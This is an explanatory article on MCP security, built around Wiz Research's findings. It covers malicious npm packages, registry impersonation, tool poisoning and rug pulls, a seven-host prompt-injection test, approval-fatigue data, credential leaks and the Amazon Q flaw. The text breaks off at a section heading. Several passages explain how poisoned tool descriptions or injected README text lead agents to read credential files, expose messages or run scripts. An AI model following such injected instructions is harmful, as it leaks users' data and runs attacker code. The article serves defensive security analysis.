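# Wiz Research on the security of Model Context Protocol servers

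## How the protocol works and what Wiz published

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, introduced it in November 2024, and OpenAI, Microsoft and Google soon backed it. Before MCP, developers wrote a fixed set of tools into each AI agent (a program in which a language model carries out tasks by operating other software). An agent that uses MCP discovers its tools while it runs, from whatever servers it can reach. This makes tools easy to add, but it also means that an agent's abilities, and the text it reads about them, can come from people its user has never dealt with.

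Wiz is a cloud security company that scans customers' systems for vulnerabilities and misconfigurations, and its Wiz Research team publishes its security findings. Google completed its purchase of Wiz on March 11, 2026, and made it part of Google Cloud, though Wiz kept its brand (Google, 2026). Wiz has a commercial interest in MCP security because it sells software that finds and protects customers' MCP servers. It also offers its own MCP server, which lets AI agents query Wiz's data about a customer's cloud.

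### Hosts, clients and servers

The user works in a Model Context Protocol (MCP) host, which is an AI application such as a coding assistant. An MCP server is a program that offers tools to the host and carries out the calls it receives. A tool might search an issue tracker, query a database or send an email. The MCP client is the part of the host that connects to a server. Under the March 2025 specification, which was current when Wiz first wrote about the subject, a host creates as many clients as it needs, and each connects to exactly one server. The July 2026 version keeps this arrangement. Wiz often uses "client" for the whole application, so its advice to pick a mature client is about which assistant to choose.

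The specification's first design principle is that "servers should be extremely easy to build", so the host handles the complicated coordination. Thousands of public servers were live by April 2025, and Wiz found MCP servers in at least 80% of the cloud environments it observed in early 2026. The same principle leaves much of the security work to the host, but the standard specifies little of that work. According to the Model Context Protocol documentation, MCP covers the exchange of context and does not dictate how applications use their models or manage the context they receive. Two hosts can therefore both comply with the protocol but differ in how much they show the user or whether they ask before running a tool.

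Servers can also send requests to the host. In the March 2025 version, a server can request "sampling", in which the host's model generates text for the server. The July 2026 version groups sampling with requests for information from the user and for the list of folders the server may work in. Servers now make all three types of request inside a reply to the client.

### One request, step by step

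Suppose a company's issue tracker has an MCP server, and a developer there asks a coding assistant which open bug reports mention the login page. Wiz breaks such a request into five steps.

1. The user sends a prompt. At this point the model has only the developer's question and the host's own instructions.
2. The client requests the tool list. The server returns the name of each tool, the parameters it accepts and a tool description, the text that explains to the model what the tool does and how to call it. Some servers demand a credential from the client before they answer. Others list their tools openly and demand one only when a call arrives.
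3. The descriptions enter the model's context, the body of text from which it works. This is the first entry point for outside text. Whoever built the server wrote the descriptions, and the model reads them together with the developer's question, usually without the developer seeing them.
4. The model issues a tool call. It produces a structured request that names the search tool and supplies "login" as the search term, and the client passes this to the server. A cautious host pauses here and asks the user to approve.
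5. The server acts. It queries the issue tracker, typically with a stored credential of its own, such as an API token or a database password.

Wiz's sequence stops before the developer gets an answer. The server still has to return the matching bug reports, which the host adds to the model's context so the model can write a reply. Like tool descriptions, these reports are outside text, and anyone who can file a bug can write one. Either can carry a prompt injection, which is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. Researchers call it tool poisoning when the injection is in a tool description.

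The steps also don't have to happen in the order listed. A client can fetch the tool list as soon as a session opens, before the user has typed anything, and Wiz says elsewhere that the model reads tool descriptions at the start of a session. A poisoned description can therefore reach the model before the user asks a question.

Credentials enter the flow at two points. The client presents a token that controls who may use the server, and a credential stored with the server controls what the server can do in the issue tracker, whoever is asking. If the stored credential can delete reports, a server built only for searching can still delete them. Ordinary access records show only part of this. Wiz points out that an identity system can identify who made a request, but not which MCP server carried it or whether the description the model read matched the one the organization had reviewed.

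### Local and remote servers

A local server runs on the same machine as the client, with the user's access. The host usually starts it by running a command from a configuration file, and the two then exchange messages through standard input and output. Wiz's *Research Briefing* (2025), the company's first detailed treatment of MCP security, describes installing a local server as "definitionally running arbitrary code on your machine". The security model is basically that of a package manager, which programmers use to install other people's code.

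A remote server is one the client reaches over a network, and another company often runs it. It has no direct access to the user's files, but it receives whatever the agent sends, which may include login tokens, internal documents or customer records. The user therefore depends on how well the operator protects that data.

The lack of direct access also protects less than it appears to. The specification requires each client to keep its server's connection separate from the others, but the descriptions and results from every server can still end up in a single model's context. A malicious remote server can therefore return text that leads the model to call a different tool, such as one that reads local files, and send back what it finds. For the same reason, Wiz cautions that running a server in a sandbox (an isolated environment with restricted access) does not stop it from triggering other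 servers and their tools.

In the protocol's first months, the typical server was a small process that a developer ran locally alongside a code editor. Later revisions of the specification made it easier to run one server over the web for many agents, and added support for OAuth, a standard for granting a program limited access through tokens instead of passwords. Software vendors began to host servers for their own products. Users of these servers no longer have to install a stranger's code, but they have to trust a shared service, and a mistake in its access control can affect many customers at once.

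### The April 2025 briefing

Rami McCarthy, a principal security researcher at Wiz, wrote the briefing, and his own site, ramimac.me, lists it among his 2025 work for the company. It appeared in April 2025, no later than the 21st, the date of its one marked revision. That revision, a line at the top, announces that Wiz's own MCP server had entered private preview. Wiz's product announcement refers customers to the briefing for the risks. Wiz was therefore promoting its own MCP product around the time it published the research, which is a reason to check the findings but not in itself a reason to doubt them. McCarthy has also published an essay, *The Sins of Security Vendor Research*, on the traps that companies like Wiz fall into.

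The briefing's thesis, summarized in its heading "New Technology, Old Risks", is that MCP repeats patterns the software industry has already seen in package registries, browser extensions and mobile apps, and that organizations can apply what they learned there.

The specification already recommended that a human approve tool calls, that hosts distrust a server's annotations (labels that mark a tool as, say, read-only or destructive), that users be able to see a tool's inputs, and that software check its outputs. It also called for secure storage of API keys, narrow tool permissions, and standard data and network security. Wiz considered these "sensible starting points" but inadequate for the growing risk.

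The reasons for that verdict are spread through the rest of the briefing. Nothing enforced the advice, and many hosts let tools run automatically despite it. Annotations come from the server, so a malicious server can label a destructive tool as harmless, and nothing in the protocol forced a tool to behave as labeled. Most of the recommendations also take effect only once a server is connected, so they do little to help users check beforehand that the server is what it appears to be. At the time, the specification had no mechanism for signing servers or fixing their versions. Wiz still held this view in 2026, when it wrote that MCP leaves security to whoever implements each host, client and server.

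The briefing made nine recommendations for organizations that wanted to use MCP anyway. Five were instructions to use trusted sources, audit servers before use, limit credentials to the access the task needs (least privilege), choose a mature client, and favor local servers. The other four were measures to consider: an internal registry, sandboxing, an allowlist of approved servers, and an MCP gateway, a proxy that controls and logs an organization's MCP traffic. The briefing also gave separate advice for people who build servers.

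The briefing drew on the specification, a look at public registries, and flaws that Wiz employees had found or demonstrated. Wiz called it a "pragmatic snapshot" and did not measure how often attackers exploited any of the weaknesses. Its thesis therefore rested mainly on analogy in April 2025.

### Inherited risks and new ones

McCarthy developed the analogy four months later in Wiz's webinar *Lessons from the Front-line*, held on August 28, 2025. He appeared with Andre Elizondo, a principal solutions engineer who works with Wiz's customers. A product marketer hosted the event, which opened with Wiz's MCP server and closed with a demonstration of the company's scanning product. The discussion in between gives Wiz's clearest division of the subject.

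McCarthy said the inherited problems were "more than half of the equation". They include supply chains that deliver untrustworthy code, software that should be private but is open to the internet, and poor control over identities and access to data. They also include ordinary programming mistakes. His example was Asana, a maker of project management software, which launched an MCP server with a caching flaw that he said had nothing to do with the protocol. Elizondo added that OAuth could establish whether a request may reach a server, but control over which tools a given user may call was still unfinished.

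McCarthy classed three problems as new: flaws in the specification itself, tool poisoning, and the rug pull, a harmful change made to a server after users have come to trust it. The distinction is not firm. McCarthy described the new terms as variants of historic vulnerabilities and compared them with SQL injection, in which an attacker slips database commands into an input field. The April briefing had also listed rug pulls among the familiar risks of package registries.

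Both placements can be right, because a rug pull can take two forms. If the attacker changes the server's code, the attack is a long-familiar problem for package registries, and existing controls such as fixed versions apply. If the attacker changes only the tool description, the model receives different instructions even though no code on the user's machine has to change. Version control on installed packages would miss this in a remote server. Wiz later advised recording a fingerprint of each description at review and comparing it every time the server sends its list. The division between inherited and new risks is useful because a security team can handle the inherited risks largely with tools it already has, but has to watch the text that reaches the model to handle the new ones.

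The moderator asked whether familiar supply chain attacks, such as typosquatting (publishing a package under a name close to a popular one), were spreading to MCP. McCarthy replied that many proofs of concept showed such attacks were viable. He said tool poisoning and rug pulls had not really been seen in the wild, and guessed that attackers still had easier targets in the infrastructure around AI systems. Within a month, an update to an email package for MCP began secretly copying agents' messages to an attacker. This fits his account fairly well, since the attacker used an ordinary package update.

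### Wiz's later work on MCP

Wiz has since published several studies relevant to the protocol, along with two undated summaries of its advice, *Inside MCP Security* and the *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security Best Practices Cheat Sheet*.

- 2025: *Leaking Secrets in the Age of AI*, on how AI-assisted development affects the leaking of credentials.
- April 29, 2026: *State of AI in the Cloud 2026*, a survey of the AI software in cloud environments, MCP servers included, which SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that day.
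- June 26, 2026: *MCP Auto-Execution*, on a vulnerability in the way Amazon's coding assistant, Amazon Q, loaded MCP servers.
- July 2026: *The risk hiding behind exposed MCP servers*, on servers that organizations leave reachable from the internet.
- About August 2026: *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure*, on attacks against honeypots, decoy systems that Wiz set up to observe intruders.
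- September 2026: *Off Guard: Breaking LiteLLM from authentication bypass to cloud compromise*, on a widely used open-source proxy for AI models that can also serve as an MCP gateway. Security Arsenal (2026) covered it on September 9.

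## Choosing and installing a server

An organization that wants its agent to send email or query a database first has to find a server that can do it. In April 2025 there was no official list of MCP servers, so developers searched GitHub or one of several unofficial registries. Independent programmers had written many of the servers they found. Wiz starts from the premise that installing a local server means running arbitrary code. That code can run as soon as the server is installed, before the agent calls a tool.

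Two malicious npm packages from 2026 collected information from users' computers without needing a language model. npm is the main public registry for JavaScript packages, and a package there can run a script as soon as someone installs it. OSV's *Malicious code in mcp-server-postgres (npm)* (2026), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, describes a package with almost the same name as the official MCP server for the Postgres database. On installation, it sent the computer's name, the working folder and some software details to an outside address. OSV's *Malicious code in mcp-server-pg (npm)* (2026) describes a similar package that also collected the user's account name and Git settings.

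### Pinning, signing and locking

Wiz compared installing an MCP server to downloading a script from the web and running it without reading it. The MCP specification had no pinning, signing or package locking, each of which would have provided a different guarantee.

Pinning a server to one version prevents unannounced updates, because a new release reaches users only when someone chooses to install it. Local servers commonly start through npx, a command that downloads and runs an npm package. Li and Gao (2025) note in *Toward Understanding Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* that npx fetches the latest version automatically.

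A publisher signs a package by attaching a cryptographic signature that anyone can check. A valid signature shows that the holder of a particular key released this exact package and that nobody has altered it since. It doesn't show that the holder is honest, and it identifies the holder only if someone has tied the key to a known company.

Locking records the exact version of a package and of everything it depends on, usually with a hash (a digital fingerprint) of each. The next installation either reproduces the same code or fails. Pinning only the server's version still allows its dependencies to change.

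Users can make up for part of this themselves, for example by writing a version number into the command that starts the server. But pinning the version blocks all updates, including security fixes, so someone has to review new releases.

One-click installers such as mcp-installer download a server and configure the host in one step. Wiz warned that this discourages people from inspecting the code or the configuration. It also removes the point at which a user might notice an unfamiliar publisher. If the package runs code during installation, the user has no later chance to catch the problem before that happens.

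### Four registry risks

Wiz listed four risks that MCP registries share with older package registries. They are typosquatting, rug pulls, impersonation (a developer falsely claims to represent a known project or company), and account takeover (an intruder uses an honest developer's account to publish a malicious update).

Typosquatting and impersonation mislead people while they are choosing a server. Typosquatting relies on someone mistyping or misreading a name, but impersonation can also fool a careful reader. Rug pulls and account takeovers affect people who have already chosen a server. In a rug pull, the publisher was never trustworthy or stopped being so. In a takeover, the publisher is also a victim, so checking the publisher's reputation won't help.

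Wiz later called these four the "most commonly seen" risks, but the evidence for them is uneven. UpGuard (2026), which sells brand-impersonation monitoring, examined 18,000 settings files for the coding assistant Claude Code and found misspelled server names, most of which were wrong only in their capitalization. UpGuard took this as evidence that agent systems are vulnerable to typosquatting. But a server's name in a settings file can be a label the user made up, so the misspellings show that people mistype names, but not that anyone installed the wrong program.

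Inconsistent naming of MCP servers may matter more than misspelled names. Developers add "mcp" or "server" to a product's name in any order, so the same server could plausibly have several names. Li and Gao found 408 groups of npm packages that shared a base name but had different additions, and in 80.6% of the groups the packages had different maintainers. Most of those maintainers may be honest, but a user can't tell from the name which package belongs to the product's maker.

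Li and Gao found ways for attackers to take over accounts, but no actual attacks. The registry mcp.so lets developers post sample configurations, and some developers had left their own credentials in them. The 5,659 samples included nine GitHub access tokens, five of which still worked in July 2025. An attacker with a suitable token could have changed the server's code in its repository.

### What a registry listing shows

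Wiz looked most closely at glama.ai, which it considered one of the more careful registries. The site showed each server's license, whether it had known vulnerabilities and whether it ran. Even so, about 100 of its 3,500 servers pointed to repositories that no longer existed. The site also marked an Azure server as "official" although it had no connection with Azure, Microsoft's cloud service.

Wiz found that glama.ai's "official" and "verified" labels confirmed neither the developer's identity nor any tie to the company named. The vulnerability and license checks might describe an older version of the code, and the code in the linked repository might not match the package people installed. These labels and checks can help a reviewer rule out a neglected server, but they can't show that a server is safe.

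Wiz treated the missing repositories as a sign that the listings were out of date. Li and Gao showed that they are also a security problem. They collected 67,057 servers from six registries in mid-2025. Four of the registries only link to code stored elsewhere, and in those they found 1,379 dead links, about 2.6% of the total and close to Wiz's figure for glama.ai. GitHub releases a deleted account's name after 90 days. In 212 cases the name was free, so anyone could have registered it, recreated the repository and taken over the listing. Another 304 servers had links that still worked only because GitHub was redirecting them from an old account name, which a stranger could also claim.

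Remote servers have the same problem with web domains. *Welcome to the Jungle* (2026), an article contributed to The Hacker News by a researcher at the security company OX Security, describes an analysis of 15,465 listed servers. Six were on expired domains that anyone could buy for $4 to $12 a year. A buyer would receive requests from every agent still set up to use the server.

The official MCP Registry, which opened in preview in September 2025 (Model Context Protocol, 2025), fixes part of this. Every server name begins with a GitHub account or a web domain, and the publisher has to prove control of it. A server listed under a company's domain therefore has a tie to that company, whereas glama.ai's "official" label did not establish one. But someone with no link to a company can still list a server named after its product under a personal GitHub account. UpGuard noted that the registry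 has no clear visual signal to help ordinary users tell the two kinds of listing apart.

According to the Model Context Protocol documentation, the official registry is still a preview and leaves code scanning to package registries such as npm and to the marketplaces that reuse its data. Socket quotes a maintainer, Antanavicius, as putting off source code scanning and defenses against tool poisoning until later versions. Wiz had hoped the registry would launch with stronger signing, pinning and locking. Publishers of container images (packages that bundle a program with everything it needs to run) can now identify an image by its digest, a hash that changes if the content does. This lets users pin the exact image, but publishers don't have to provide a digest.

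Checking servers is left to marketplaces, which have done little of it. OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* reports that 9 of 11 registries accepted a malicious test server. UpGuard found 57 servers in GitHub's curated registry, all from established providers. It found more than 17,000 in mcp.so, where the criteria for "official" were vague. Across the registries UpGuard studied, for each official server from a known brand, there were 3 to 15 unverified ones using the brand's name. UpGuard counted these by matching names, so the total includes well-meant community projects.

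### What Wiz's advice stops and misses

Wiz's first recommendation, to use only trusted sources, protects against typosquatting and impersonation if the user starts from the vendor's own documentation rather than a search. This has become easier. In Wiz's August 2025 webinar, McCarthy said that the norm was moving from searching GitHub for a company's name to asking the company for its server. The recommendation doesn't protect against account takeovers, because the malicious release comes from the vendor's real account.

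Auditing a server before use can expose code that is malicious from the start, abandoned projects and unsafe settings, but not a rug pull that hasn't happened yet. A short trial may also miss harmful behavior that is already present. *Deadbugz* (Fogel, 2026), a Pillar Security report, describes a server that offered harmless text tools and, after three ordinary calls, changed their descriptions to tell the agent to look for credentials. A reviewer could have found the trigger by reading the server's public code, but probably not by only trying the tools. The attacker tried to spread the server by proposing configuration changes to other people's projects, but none of the 23 proposals had been merged when Fogel checked.

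An internal registry gives employees a curated set of servers, which removes most of the opportunity for typosquatting and impersonation. It can also block rug pulls if it stores reviewed copies, because a harmful update can't reach employees until someone approves it. A registry that only links to npm lets updates through without review, and no registry can hold a copy of a remote server, whose operator can change the code at any time. McCarthy had seen internal registries succeed at many companies, partly because they give developers an approved way to experiment. He thought a complete ban would be hard to enforce in a company used to adopting new tools.

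The official registry doesn't accept private servers, and its maintainers don't support companies that want to run their own copy of its software. But they publish a common interface that private registries can adopt so that hosts can read from those registries.

An internal registry doesn't stop anyone from installing a server from elsewhere, but an allowlist blocks whatever the organization has not approved. Wiz suggested that companies already using allowlists for ordinary programs extend them to MCP servers, and that others at least find out which servers they have. Many local servers start through npx, so a rule that approves only the launcher allows every package on npm. Approving a server by name also allows its next update, even if that update is harmful. In a later guide, Wiz therefore combines the allowlist with signing and version pinning, and asks for a security review of each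 new server.

### The postmark-mcp case

Companies use Postmark to send email from their software. In September 2025, someone unconnected to Postmark published an npm package called postmark-mcp. According to Koi, the security company that discovered the attack, the publisher copied the code of Postmark's genuine MCP server from GitHub and gave the package the same name. The first fifteen versions worked as expected, but the next added one line that sent a blind copy of every outgoing email to an outside address.

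The case combined impersonation with a rug pull. Postmark confirmed that the package was not its own and that it had never published its MCP server on npm. The publisher later deleted the package, but copies that people had already installed kept running.

Koi wrote that such a tool can be legitimate "for months" before it becomes malicious, but postmark-mcp had almost no history. Snyk's *Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails* dates the first release to September 15 and the last to September 17. Someone who didn't check those dates could mistake its fifteen versions for a track record.

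The scale is also uncertain. Koi guessed that a fifth of the package's 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use, and so estimated that 300 organizations were affected. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* gives a total of about 1,643 downloads before removal. Wiz's description of the package as "widely installed" is therefore generous.

Wiz's guide also says that the attack surface opened "when the tool description entered model context", but Snyk's comparison of the code contradicts this. The only notable change between the last clean version and the final malicious one was in the server's program code, and Snyk states that the attack did not rely on prompts or poisoned context. The server added the extra recipient after the model called an email tool, so a user who approved each call would have seen nothing wrong.

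| Control | Effect on this attack |
|---|---|
| Checking Postmark's documentation | Would have exposed the package as unofficial |
| Auditing the code before first use | Would have passed the early versions, but could have caught the harmful one |
| Pinning or locking an early version | Would have kept the harmful update out |
| Signing | Little help, since the same person published every version |
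| Internal registry of reviewed copies | Would have worked if someone compared each update with the last |
| Hashing tool descriptions | Would have missed a change in the code |
| Restricting the server's network access | Would have missed it, because the copies left through Postmark's own service |

Hashing is still worth doing alongside pinning, because it would detect the server Fogel described, whose descriptions changed while it was running.

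Twenty days before the harmful release, McCarthy remarked that tool-oriented attacks had hardly appeared in the wild. Li and Gao's data from that summer support him. Among 44,499 tools, they found 14 whose malicious descriptions gave the model direct instructions, and most of those looked like demonstrations. They may have missed some because they searched only Python servers and used a narrow filter. By August 2026, Fogel's case showed that at least one attacker was trying the method on real projects.

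### Local or remote

Wiz's advice to favor local servers seems to conflict with its warning that they run arbitrary code. The briefing doesn't explain the preference, but one argument for it is that an organization can read a local server's code, pin its version and sandbox it, none of which it can do with a remote server. As OX Security's researcher notes in The Hacker News, a remote server may run different code from what its public repository shows. Local servers are therefore easier to control if someone checks them, though they are more dangerous than remote ones if nobody does.

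Many users don't check, and postmark-mcp was a local server. In the Wiz webinar four months after the briefing, both speakers welcomed the growing number of servers that software vendors run themselves. Elizondo said remote servers from vendors solved part of the trust problem. This is mostly a shift in emphasis, since the briefing had already made an exception for "well vetted tools from security-minded vendors".

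Who runs the server and whose code it runs matter more than where it runs. A company that uses Postmark already trusts Postmark with its email, so connecting to a server that Postmark runs adds no new party to trust. A remote server from anyone else adds one, and sometimes two. UpGuard found that the most used server for GitHub on the marketplace Smithery ran on Smithery's machines but took its code from an individual's GitHub account, so its users depended on the security of both. For a service an organization already uses, the vendor's own server is usually the better choice, even if it is remote. For work on local files, or where the vendor offers no server, a reviewed and pinned local server is safer than a stranger's remote one.

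## Setting up the client: tool approval, prompt injection and credentials

After choosing a server, an organization connects it to a host, usually by adding an entry to the host's settings. At this stage, the organization also decides whether the host can run tools without the user's approval and which credentials the server receives. These two choices largely determine how much harm a malicious instruction can do.

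### Automatic running

A language model can't reliably distinguish the user's instructions from the tool descriptions and results it reads alongside them, so text written by a stranger can trigger a tool call. If the host asks for approval before each call, the user has a chance to notice one that has nothing to do with their request. That chance is lost if the host runs tools automatically.

Wiz objected that running tools automatically means trusting whatever they return and increases the damage a compromised server can do. Gal Nagli, a Wiz researcher, demonstrated the risk by running code on the host's machine through an outside server meant for reading GitHub documentation.

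Wiz described running tools automatically as "explicitly against the guidance" in the MCP specification. That is accurate, but the guidance is only a recommendation. Both the first version, Model Context Protocol (2024), and Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) use "SHOULD" for human approval, whereas the specification uses "MUST" for requirements.

### How attackers mislead a host

The briefing listed several weaknesses in how hosts handle tools, including tool name conflicts. An attacker can give a tool the same name as a common one, such as "search", so that the model calls the attacker's tool instead of the real one. The July 2026 specification does not require tool names to be unique across servers. Model Context Protocol recommends that hosts add a server identifier to each tool's name, but warns them not to rely on the name a server gives itself, because two servers can use the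 same one.

Slash command hijacking exploits a similar overlap. Many hosts let users type shortcuts such as /deploy, and a malicious server can offer a command with the same name as a trusted one. Because the user intends to run a command, an approval prompt helps only if it shows which server will receive the command.

Indirect prompt injection can work through a legitimate server. An attacker can put instructions in a project's README file or in a commit message (a programmer's note on a change), and the server will deliver them to the model. Checking the server's publisher and code therefore doesn't protect against this attack.

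The briefing didn't list tool poisoning separately, although it is closely related. A poisoned tool can do harm without running, because the model reads its description beforehand. The US National Security Agency's guidance, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), describes a demonstration in which researchers connected a host to a trusted server for WhatsApp and to a malicious server. The malicious server's descriptions led the host to expose the user's messages. To hide the attack, the researchers added a rug pull, so the harmful description appeared only after the server's second use.

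Some hosts come with guardrails against malicious prompts. Wiz called these inconsistent and incomplete, and noted that they were generally not designed for MCP. Wiz gave no measurements, but later researchers have tested several hosts.

### A comparison of seven hosts

In *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested seven hosts in November 2025. They set up a malicious server with poisoned tools, connected each host to it and made ordinary requests, such as adding two numbers. The four attacks were designed to make the host read files containing credentials, record the user's activity with other tools, show a link with a disguised destination, and download and run a script.

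They rated a result safe if the host prevented the attack, partial if the attack went ahead with warnings or limits, and unsafe if it succeeded undetected.

| Host | Reading files | Logging activity | Disguised link | Running a script |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Desktop | Safe | Partial | Safe | Safe |
| Cursor | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Cline | Safe | Safe | Safe | Unsafe |
| Continue | Safe | Safe | Partial | Safe |
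| Gemini CLI | Partial | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Claude Code | Partial | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Langflow | Partial | Partial | Safe | Partial |

Of the 28 results, 16 were safe, 7 partial and 5 unsafe. Huang and colleagues named Claude Desktop and Cline as the most secure hosts, but their results don't clearly support that ranking. Claude Desktop had three safe results and one partial, as did Continue, Gemini CLI and Claude Code. Cline ran the script.

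Some of the ratings are also hard to interpret. Cursor and Cline ran the script "when explicitly instructed", so the user's request may have mattered more than the poisoned description. Gemini CLI and Claude Code were safe from the disguised link because they run in a text terminal, where the test's clickable link could not appear.

Huang and colleagues argue that the choice of host matters more than the choice of model. Claude Desktop and Claude Code both ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 but differed on two of the four attacks, which is evidence that the host matters. But Cursor used its default mix of models, so its poor results may be partly due to the models. Much of Claude Desktop's protection also came from the model's refusals, so an organization that changes the model could lose that protection.

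Five of the seven hosts passed tool descriptions to the model without checking them, and the other two checked them only partially. This finding is probably more useful than the ranking, since the tested versions are now a year old.

### Approval by habit

An approval prompt protects users only if they read it. Huang and colleagues note that some approval windows show long values only if the user scrolls sideways, so stolen text can be out of view. Users who see many prompts may also stop reading them.

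Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the permission prompts in Claude Code, the company's coding assistant. Most of those prompts are probably for safe commands, so the figure alone doesn't show carelessness. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. In each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

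An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. In August 2026 Anthropic began making this check the default for Claude Code on several plans, in place of asking the user each time. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful, and Anthropic was evaluating its own product. Even so, the gap is large enough to cast doubt on the assumption that asking the user is safer.

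Evidence on prompt injection is more mixed. In tests commissioned by Anthropic, Trajectory Labs ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each through MCP tools that control a web browser. No attack succeeded against three Claude models with the automated check on. But attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average without it, so nearly all of the resistance came from the models. The effect of a check is clearer with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, where an automated reviewer in OpenAI's own coding tool cut successful attacks from 19.03% to 5.83%.

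Wiz's warning still applies to hosts that run tools without any check. Its 2025 advice to look for good approval flows should now extend to automatic screening, because a host that asks users about every call may protect them less than one that screens calls automatically and asks about only a few. Claude Code users rejected 39% of plans but only 3% of individual permission requests, which suggests that people pay more attention to larger decisions. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

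Tool annotations could help a host decide when to ask the user for approval. Model Context Protocol (2026) suggests that a host might automatically approve a tool that a trusted server labels read-only, and ask the user to confirm one labeled destructive. But a read-only call can still bring in a prompt injection, so the host has to remain cautious about what the model does next.

An approval can also stay in effect after the approved command changes. Check Point Research found that Cursor tied approval of a server to its name in the configuration file. An attacker who could edit that file in a shared project could wait for a user to approve a harmless command and then replace it, and Cursor ran the new command without asking again.

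### How credentials reach a server

According to Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP*, most servers receive their credentials for outside services through command-line arguments or environment variables (named values passed to a program when it starts). The host often reads these credentials from a configuration file that stores them in plain text. Trail of Bits found that on macOS, every user of the computer could read Claude Desktop's file.

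A server can also receive credentials that nobody entered in its configuration, because a program normally inherits the environment variables of the program that started it. If a developer's coding assistant has cloud credentials in its environment, a local server it starts can receive them too, even if the server was only meant to format text. Reviewing the configuration file would not reveal this.

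Trail of Bits recommends OAuth with short-lived, narrow tokens. For services that don't support OAuth, it recommends the operating system's encrypted credential store.

Plain-text configuration files are a bigger problem when developers publish them with their code. For Wiz's *Leaking Secrets in the Age of AI*, researchers scanned thousands of public repositories in 2025 and found hundreds of valid secrets, such as API keys. About 40% of these could affect companies, and more than half of those were in employees' personal repositories, which employers may not think to scan.

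Wiz named mcp.json, a common MCP configuration file, as a source of leaked secrets. It found that the setup instructions for several servers, including GitHub's official one, had users write credentials directly into the file. Wiz gave no separate count for mcp.json, and notebooks (files that combine code with its output) were by far the largest source, so the scan doesn't show how much MCP added to the problem.

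Wiz also counted four of the five most common types of leaked secret as AI-related in its summary, but three in the body of the article. Wiz acknowledged that the study wasn't systematic, and the company sells a secrets scanner.

GitGuardian, which also sells secrets detection, found 24,008 unique secrets in MCP-related configuration files on public GitHub, of which 2,117 were valid. That is small compared with the 28.65 million new secrets it found in public GitHub commits in 2025. Wiz reported in October 2025 that leaks through mcp.json and other AI configuration files in code editor extensions had risen over the year, but again gave no separate figure (Wiz's *Dismantling a Critical Supply Chain Risk in VSCode Extension Marketplaces*).

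### The Amazon Q flaw

Amazon Q Developer is a coding assistant that runs inside editors such as Visual Studio Code. In April 2026, Wiz found a flaw in it, CVE-2026-12957, that combined automatic running with inherited credentials.

An attacker could place an MCP configuration file in a code repository. When a developer opened the project with Amazon Q active, the assistant read the file and ran the command in it to start a local server. The new process inherited the developer's environment, which often includes credentials for Amazon Web Services (AWS) and other cloud services.

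The command ran when the server started, before any tool call, so requiring approval for individual tool calls wouldn't have helped. The attack also didn't depend on misleading a model.

In Wiz's test, the command retrieved the identity behind the current AWS session and sent it to an outside address. This showed that an attacker's process could use the developer's credentials. The Hacker News noted that further damage would depend on the developer's cloud permissions, and reported no known exploitation of the flaw.

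Wiz reported the flaw to Amazon on April 20, and Amazon deployed a fix on May 12. Amazon published its bulletin on June 23, and Wiz published its account on June 26. The fix was in version 1.65.0 of the underlying software, but AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026) recommends updating to the latest plugin because version 1.69.0 also fixed a related flaw.

Wiz and AWS disagree about whether the developer had to trust the project folder before the attack could work. Visual Studio Code can ask whether the user trusts a folder, and it restricts some features if the user says no. Wiz wrote that Amazon Q loaded the file with "no prompt, no consent, no workspace trust check". AWS wrote that the attack "requires the user to trust the workspace when prompted".

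The Hacker News reads Wiz as saying that there was no separate consent step for the MCP server. This fits the fix, which added one, but Wiz also wrote that no trust check prevented the command from running in untrusted folders. A developer who declined to trust the folder was safe if AWS is right, but still exposed if Wiz is right. Neither company describes testing this case, so their accounts don't show which is right.

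Even by Amazon's account, the consent was weak, because a developer may trust a folder to work on its code without realizing that this also starts a server with access to cloud credentials. Amazon Q now shows a warning and lets the developer reject the command, but this protection still depends on the developer reading the prompt. Wiz also recommends that hosts give new processes only the environment variables they need, but neither company mentions such a change in Amazon Q.

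### Testing Wiz's advice

Wiz advised organizations to pick a mature client and judge it by its audit records, approval flows, permission controls and overall security. These criteria are sound, but a client's popularity and the size of its maker are poor substitutes for them. Researchers found a flaw in Amazon Q, which comes from one of the largest cloud companies, and related flaws in Claude Code, Cursor and Windsurf.

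An organization can use a harmless server of its own to test whether a host prompts for approval before starting a server from a project's file, prompts again when the command or a tool description changes, and shows the full input to each call. It should repeat these tests after major updates, which can change the host's behavior.

Sandboxing limits what a server can do directly. Wiz suggested running servers in containers, restricting their network access and filtering the requests they make to the operating system. These measures can stop a malicious server from reading the user's files or contacting an unknown address. In the case of the Amazon Q flaw, the developer didn't know the project contained a server, so sandboxing would have helped only if it had covered the whole editor or if Amazon Q had sandboxed every server it started.

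As Wiz warned, a sandboxed server can still act through other servers' tools by misleading the model. Limiting a token's scope helps because the outside service enforces the limit, whatever the model does. The NSA describes a case in which users of the GitHub MCP server gave it broad read and write access to their public and private repositories. This allowed malicious or compromised tools to copy private content into a public repository.

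Suppose a developer only wants an agent to summarize bug reports, and one report contains a prompt injection. With the broad token, the agent could at worst publish private code or alter the company's software through GitHub. With a read-only token, it can do neither through GitHub, but it could still read private code and send it out through another connected tool, such as email. The token should therefore also cover only the repository whose bug reports the agent needs.

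## Running a server or gateway: network exposure and authentication

An organization that runs its own MCP server has to decide who can reach it and what each caller can do. It has to make the same decisions for a gateway, which puts many servers behind one address.

### Advice to server builders

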